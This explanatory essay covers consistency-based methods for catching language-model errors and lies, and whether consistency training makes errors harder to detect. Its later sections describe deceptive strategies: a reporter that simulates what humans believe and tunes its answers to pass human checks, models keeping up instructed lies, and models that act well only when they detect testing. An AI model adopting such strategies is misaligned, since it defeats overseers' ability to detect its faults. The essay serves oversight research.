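Harmless variation between answers can still cause false alarms. When asked for the launch date of a television service, a model sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged them as a confabulation. A stricter definition of "the same meaning" produces more of these false alarms, but with a looser one the method may miss a real conflict between two dates in 1998.

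Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's most likely answer to each question, sampled 15 more and separated the errors that were the same in all 16 from the rest. Semantic entropy gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one 82 to 92% of the time for the varying errors, but only 36 to 54% of the time for the repeated ones, which is about as good as guessing.

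In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, and sometimes more. If that pattern holds for current models, repeated sampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

### Asking a second model

A different model might not repeat the same mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly made an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a better error detector. They ran the first model's answers through a second model and trained a classifier on the internal states of both.

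The choice of second model depends on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that, on general knowledge exams, a model of similar size from another family was as good at exposing errors as a much stronger model, but that a stronger model helped on open-ended trivia questions.

However, models share more errors than chance would predict. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what two checkers will both miss. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

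*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims will both accept 1% of them if their errors are independent, and 3.7% if the correlation is 0.3. In that case, replacing one checker with a more independent but less accurate one could easily make the pair worse. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open models using classifiers that read the models' internal states. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it did not fall.

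They also devised a way for a checker to prove, without knowing any right answers, that two models share errors. The checker gives both models a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims can't both be true. If both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they also share an error, but the checker can't distinguish this from both models being right.

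On three sets of questions, between 8% and 37% of the claims that typical pairs of models accepted were false, but the test could prove only 2% to 11% of those claims false. It couldn't detect most of the other false claims because a consistent pair of answers doesn't show which claim is true.

### Questioning a suspected liar

A detective may ask a suspect many questions in the hope of exposing a false story. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) tried a version of this on language models in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. They counted a false answer as a lie only if the model gave the right answer when asked in the ordinary way. A checker who suspects a particular answer can therefore often expose such a lie by asking again in a new conversation.

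Pressing the model in the same conversation was much less useful. When they instructed GPT-3.5 to lie and then asked follow-up questions about the lie, it stood by its false answer more than 80% of the time. They therefore used questions that had nothing to do with the lie:

1. After a suspicious answer, ask a fixed yes-or-no question and record the reply.
2. Return the conversation to the point just after the suspicious answer, and ask another. Continue until the model has answered all 48.
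3. Give the replies to a simple statistical classifier, which estimates the probability that the earlier answer was a lie.

Some of the questions were meaningless, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" Even these helped, so the method works by recognizing a pattern in how models reply after lying, not by catching them in a contradiction. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not know what causes the pattern. Unlike a pure consistency check, the classifier also needs known lies and honest answers to learn from.

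The classifier was trained only on lies that GPT-3.5 told on instruction, but it also worked on other models, on sycophantic answers and on lies that models told while playing a salesperson. It was not tested on lies that a model had learned to tell through reinforcement learning, which may matter more to developers. All the models are now several generations old.

### Looking for truth inside the network

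If a model's answers might be misleading, a checker could look for contradictions in its activations instead. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues introduced a method called contrast-consistent search:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions, and subtract the average for each ending so that the method cannot simply detect the last word.
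3. Train a small classifier, or probe, to turn the activations into probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. The training minimizes (*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from satisfying the first by giving 0.5 to everything. Lower scores are better, and a probe that gives 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.05. The probe is trained without being given the right answers. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features of a statement other than its truth would reverse this consistently between "Yes" and "No".

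Reversing every verdict of a probe leaves its score unchanged, so the checker still needs another way to tell which end of the scale means "true". A deeper problem is that many other features also satisfy the condition. For example, a probe could mark the "Yes" version as true whenever the question contains the word "banana", and the "No" version as true otherwise. This probe would get a perfect score because it marks exactly one version of every question as true.

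*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved this for arbitrary yes-or-no features. The problem also occurred in its experiments, where adding a fictional character's opinion to the text could lead the probe to track that opinion instead of the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method tends to find whatever feature stands out most once the difference between "Yes" and "No" has been removed, and that feature may not be knowledge.

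Consistency therefore narrows down what a probe might be measuring but doesn't identify it. A developer with even a small set of reliable answers can rule out the banana probe and find out which end of the scale means "true". This is harder on questions where people don't know the answers.

### Deciding what to do about a contradiction

None of these methods shows which answer is wrong, so the checker has to take a further step. In their 1991 paper *Making Inconsistency Respectable*, the logicians Dov Gabbay and Anthony Hunter argued that a contradiction should prompt some action, though not necessarily an immediate repair. The system might ask the user, or switch some of its rules on and others off. A tax office may want to keep a contradiction in someone's records because it is a reason to investigate.

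On this view, a designer has to supply rules for responding to each kind of contradiction. Paraconsistent logic keeps a conflict over valve V from affecting conclusions about the alarm, but it doesn't include an instruction to check the valve. Gabbay and Hunter wanted the system to have one.

Software engineers had a practical reason to take up the idea. In a large project, customers, designers and programmers each write partial descriptions of the same program, and these often conflict for months. Forcing everyone to agree at once can make people settle questions before they know enough. In 1991 Robert Balzer proposed marking the conflicting data so that other parts of a program could avoid it or handle it specially. In 1994 Gabbay and Hunter worked with Anthony Finkelstein, Jeff Kramer and Bashar Nuseibeh on a system that compares such descriptions and follows rules about how to respond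 to each conflict. Nuseibeh, Steve Easterbrook and Alessandra Russo later described a range of possible responses, which might look like this at the plant:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Investigate and correct | Send someone to look at valve V, then fix the false record |
| Wait | Leave the conflict until tomorrow's inspection, because nobody needs the outlet today |
| Isolate | Keep answering questions about the alarm, but give no advice that depends on the valve |
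| Reduce the harm | Keep the outlet shut, which is safe whichever record is true |
| Ignore | Accept that two thermometers differ by a tenth of a degree |

The right response depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort it would take to investigate. Waiting makes sense only if someone keeps track of the conflict. Otherwise the plant may collect hundreds of warnings that nobody reads, especially if most are false alarms.

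In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of responding to contradictory forecasts. They had GPT-5.1 forecast events along with related questions, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. The second probability can't be higher than the first. They then trained a small model to read all the related forecasts, with GPT-5.1's reasons for each, and revise them. In the table, negative numbers are improvements, and inconsistency means that the probabilities of opposite or alternative outcomes don't add up to 1.

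| Response to conflicting forecasts | Change in forecasting error | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model rereads the reasons | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same event | −6.6% | −42% |
| Adjust the numbers until they fit | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask an untrained model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |

Adjusting the numbers removed every contradiction but made the forecasts only slightly more accurate, and the untrained model made them less accurate. The trained model left some contradictions in place and improved accuracy the most. Its improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7% without GPT-5.1's reasons. It had also learned from the real outcomes of earlier events. The contradictions showed where two lines of reasoning conflicted, and the reasons and past outcomes helped the model determine which was more reliable.

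## Does training against contradictions make errors harder to detect?

When a model contradicts itself about valve V, a developer can find out which answer is wrong, or can train the model to stop contradicting itself. Training might leave the next checker with less to go on:

1. A check for contradictions catches an error only if the model answers differently in some other context.
2. Training for agreement makes the answers more alike.
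3. Some errors survive the training, and the model now repeats them in every context.
4. Contradictions therefore disappear faster than errors do, and a larger share of the errors passes the check.

Suppose a model answers 800 yes-or-no questions correctly in 90% of contexts and another 200 correctly in 30%, independently in each context. A checker asks every question in two contexts. Some training to give the same answer across contexts changes the two rates to 99% and 5%, and more training makes the model always give the answer it gave most often before.

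| | Before training | After some training | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 80.2% | 80% |
| Questions with two different answers | 228 | 35 | 0 |
| Questions with two wrong answers | 106 | 181 | 200 |
| Share of questions with an error that the check catches | 68% | 16% | 0% |

The model becomes slightly more accurate, but the number of questions it gets wrong without any warning nearly doubles.

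Whether the training helps depends on what people do with the warnings. If they ignore them, training lowers the share of wrong answers users get from 22% to 20%. If the checker looks up the truth behind all 228 contradictions, the untrained model's error rate falls to 10.6%, while the fully trained model's stays at 20%. Looking up about 40 of the 228 would be enough to bring the untrained model's error rate down to 20%.

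### Which steps have evidence behind them

Step 1 is true by definition, and many experiments support step 2. For step 3, von Rad and colleagues found that more facts were wrong in all 12 languages after training for agreement without correct answers.

Their figures also give a rough size for the effect in step 4. A fact that a model gets right in some languages and wrong in others always produces a contradiction, so a check of all 12 languages can miss only facts that the model gets wrong in every one. In OLMo 2 7B, the model trained mostly on English, these made up 1.5% of the facts with any error before training and 4.4% after it. The share nearly tripled, but the check would still have caught over 95% of the faulty facts. A check of only two languages would miss many more.

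The effect may be large in capable models, but this is a conjecture. It is also unclear how far the effect extends to other ways of finding errors. Tan and colleagues compared several error detectors on mistakes that varied between samples and on those a model repeated every time. The table shows how often each detector rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, where guessing would score 50%. The ranges cover four models and two sets of questions.

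| Detector | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| The probability the model gave its answer | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| A classifier that reads the model's internal states | 86–96% | 75–86% |
| The same, with a second model's internal states added | 89–98% | 81–93% |

Repeated errors were harder to find with every method, including methods that never compare answers. But these errors arose naturally, and Tan and colleagues don't know what caused them. Errors learned from popular misconceptions in the training text might be hard to detect for reasons that don't apply to errors that consistency training has made uniform. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests the same detectors on one model before and after consistency training.

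The type of training may matter too. Irpan and colleagues found that copying answers does not necessarily make a model's internal states more alike, so a classifier that reads those states might still find traces of the old disagreement. Training that matches the internal states directly seems more likely to erase those traces.

### A model that reports what people would believe

The surviving errors in these examples are accidents. Training could also favor a model that misleads people in a consistent way. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, analyzed this possibility in its 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The report imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, works out what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions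 such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter by grading its answers, and two very different reporters could get full marks:

- A direct translator gives the answer that the predictor's information supports.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the video misleads people. If a robber takes the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

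Comparing answers across inputs might expose the human simulator. Suppose two robberies are almost identical, but a person could spot the tampering in only one of the videos. A reporter that mentions tampering only for that video is probably tracking what people can see.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* also describes a subtler clue. Suppose a certain pattern of memory access helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor has learned this, but people have not. When the pattern occurs, there is a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who sees it looking safe has no reason to prefer either explanation, so the human simulator divides the probability evenly between them:

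| When the pattern occurs | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% |

Two events that occur independently in the vault, each with a 25% chance, would coincide about 6% of the time. The human simulator's answers almost never include both, because either one is enough to explain the video. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers show this pattern.

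A reporter could learn to "look consistent according to the checks that a human can apply". It could start with the human simulator's answers, search for correlations that would look suspicious, and adjust the answers to remove them. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that some such strategy probably always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth.

Cheating might still take more work than honesty. A human simulator that treats each input separately does nothing to keep its answers consistent, and if developers choose the inputs at random, it would have to prepare for an enormous number of comparisons. However, the work of cheating depends mainly on how complicated people's picture of the world is, while the work of honest translation grows with the predictor. In the report's example, the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human picture,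 and the cheating reporter can find people's mistakes with a model only twice the size of that picture, so cheating would take less work.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this argument "very far from watertight" and says some consistency check might give honesty a large advantage. The vault is a thought experiment, but real checks have the same limit. Fluri and colleagues, for example, define a consistency check by relations that people can verify. A measure often becomes less reliable once developers train a model to score well on it, and Paleka and colleagues warn that this could happen to consistency scores.

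### Why a consistent model might be easier to check

Pres and colleagues expect consistency training to make errors easier to detect, because a consistent model is more predictable and easier to audit. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of contexts. A tester who tries 100 contexts at random has a 37% chance of missing it. If the model gave the same advice in every context, the first test would reveal it.

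That benefit depends on the tester recognizing the fault. Most people would need only one reply to recognize that advice to mix bleach and ammonia is dangerous, so uniform behavior makes such faults easier to test for. For a claim that nobody can look up, a contradiction may be the only sign that something is wrong, and uniform answers remove it.

Pres and colleagues also want models' descriptions of themselves to match their behavior. An auditor could ask a model whether it would refuse a certain request, then make the request and compare. Or the model could write prompts that it predicts would make it break a rule, and the auditor could try them. They note that models currently often describe themselves as well-behaved on questionnaires and then act differently. Training would reward descriptions that match the behavior. They suggest that a model trained this way might report an intention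 to deceive, instead of leaving auditors to uncover it.

They also argue that deception becomes harder to sustain as the number of linked questions grows. A hundred questions about the same events produce 4,950 pairs of answers that could contradict each other. However, the model that Pacchiardi and colleagues told to lie usually maintained its lies under follow-up questions, without special training in consistency. If developers also penalize every contradiction they find, they may train a deceptive model to lie more consistently. The outcome depends on whether producing a false story that passes all the checks takes more work than answering honestly, as it does in the vault. No experiment has settled that question.

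### When the inconsistency is the danger

A model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere is inconsistent in a way that nobody would want to preserve. Gautam and colleagues used consistency training to close a gap of roughly this kind. The gap came from a technique called inoculation prompting. Developers sometimes want a model to learn from data that also contains bad behavior. They add a prompt to each example that describes the bad behavior, so that the model associates it with the prompt and behaves normally without it. The experiment went as follows:

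1. They trained three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, on reckless advice about extreme sports. Each example began with a prompt describing a model that gives risky sports advice but is otherwise helpful and harmless.
2. They asked eight unrelated questions, five times each. Without the prompt, almost none of the answers were misaligned. With it, 28.9% to 40.4% were, depending on the model.
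3. They collected 200 answers that each model gave without the prompt, and trained it to give the same answers with the prompt.
4. They asked the eight questions again. With the prompt, under 2% of the answers were now misaligned, and the rate without it stayed near zero.

Giving the models 200 ordinary instructions and answers instead closed only part of the gap, so extra training alone does not explain the result.

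To check whether the training had removed the misalignment or only hidden it from the original test, Gautam and colleagues tried 17 prompts that the training had not used. Some reworded the original prompt, and others hinted at it, for instance by giving the model a persona. The sports models gave misaligned answers to at most 3% of questions under any of these reworded or indirect prompts. Similar models trained on bad medical or financial advice did about as well, except under the most extreme general prompt, which told the model to be malicious and evil. The training had therefore mostly removed the misalignment, at least for prompts similar to the original.

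The experiment was easier than the problem it resembles. Gautam and colleagues knew which phrase triggered the bad behavior because they had put it there. A model that distinguishes tests from real use might rely on cues its developers have not identified, and they could not then write the paired prompts the training needs. Gautam and colleagues also knew which behavior to copy. Copying in the other direction would have spread the reckless advice to every conversation. The results may not carry over to other faults either, since Africa and Mani found that consistency training tends to weaken brittle faults but strengthen sycophancy.

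### Could the pressure produce a stable self?

Pres and colleagues also worry that their own proposal could help a model recognize when it is being tested. A model under strong pressure to be consistent in many contexts could memorize a separate answer for each one, but learning a general representation of what it is and how it tends to act would be more efficient. The model could then apply what it has learned about how developers test AI systems to its own situation.

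Training against contradictions would be most dangerous if the model became consistent by following a single bad strategy, such as appearing well-behaved whenever someone is watching. Its answers in tests would all agree, so comparing them would not reveal the strategy.

Pres and colleagues don't consider this objection decisive. They expect a consistent model that describes itself faithfully to be easier to oversee on balance, though both the objection and their reply rest on argument rather than findings. They recommend continuing to test models for deception and for awareness of being tested, and they advise against relying heavily on human judges of consistency, who can be fooled by plausible explanations.

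### Keeping some of the warnings

A developer might get some of the benefits of consistency without losing every warning of errors by keeping certain checks out of training. In the closest test, Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts without retraining it. They gave GPT-4o-mini a question and a related one, then adjusted the forecasts until they were consistent. If the model gave an event a 50% chance and a paraphrase of the same event 60%, the adjusted forecast would be about 55%. Contradictions of the targeted kind became smaller, but neither accuracy nor the scores on other checks reliably improved. Checks left out of the process could therefore still reveal faults that the adjustment had not fixed. The 17 extra prompts in Gautam and colleagues' experiment provide a small test of the same idea on models that had been through consistency training.

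Leaving some checks out of training becomes a weaker safeguard if consistency training works as well as its advocates hope. Pres and colleagues want training on some relations to improve consistency on others, which would also make the model fail fewer of the checks left out. A developer could not tell from this whether the model's errors had gone or had only become consistent with one another. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random for each question, or having another program search for checks that the model will fail, but they leave both ideas to future work.

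Another option is to train for agreement only on questions with verified answers and leave other contradictions alone. Von Rad and colleagues tested part of this by training on correct answers, which avoided the rise in facts wrong everywhere but made fewer facts right everywhere. Gautam and colleagues tried a weaker version, in which an automatic judge removed bad or incoherent answers before the models copied them. Training on the remaining answers, about 126 of 200, worked about as well as training on all of them, but so few of the original answers were misaligned that this was not a demanding test. Neither experiment measured whether contradictions on unverified questions remained useful as warnings.

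Developers could also log each contradiction before training removes it. This would take little extra work, and in Paleka and colleagues' method the calculation that repairs a set of forecasts also gives the size of the contradiction. In the 1,000-question example, the log would list 228 questions, and after full training the model would get 84 of those wrong. If the developer then checked the model's answers to 50 questions from the log, about 18 would be wrong, compared with about 10 in a random sample of 50 from all the questions. The other 116 errors would not be in the log, because the model had already given the same answer in both contexts. Nobody seems to have tested such a log on a trained model.

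Measuring accuracy separately from agreement has the best support, because it has already exposed failures. With this method, Paleka and colleagues found that their more consistent forecasts were not reliably better, and Liu and colleagues found that some ways of making English and Swahili answers agree made the English answers worse. The method requires some questions with known answers. Average accuracy can still hide the damage, so developers should also count the errors that a model repeats in every context.

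Developers can also preserve disagreement between models while making each one more consistent. *Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests training several reporters in different ways and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A single report of tampering deserves attention because reporters that have learned to imitate human beliefs will miss whatever people miss. The proposal is untested, but Tan and colleagues' results offer some support, since adding a second model's internal states made repeated errors easier to find. The protection would disappear if developers then trained the reporters to agree.
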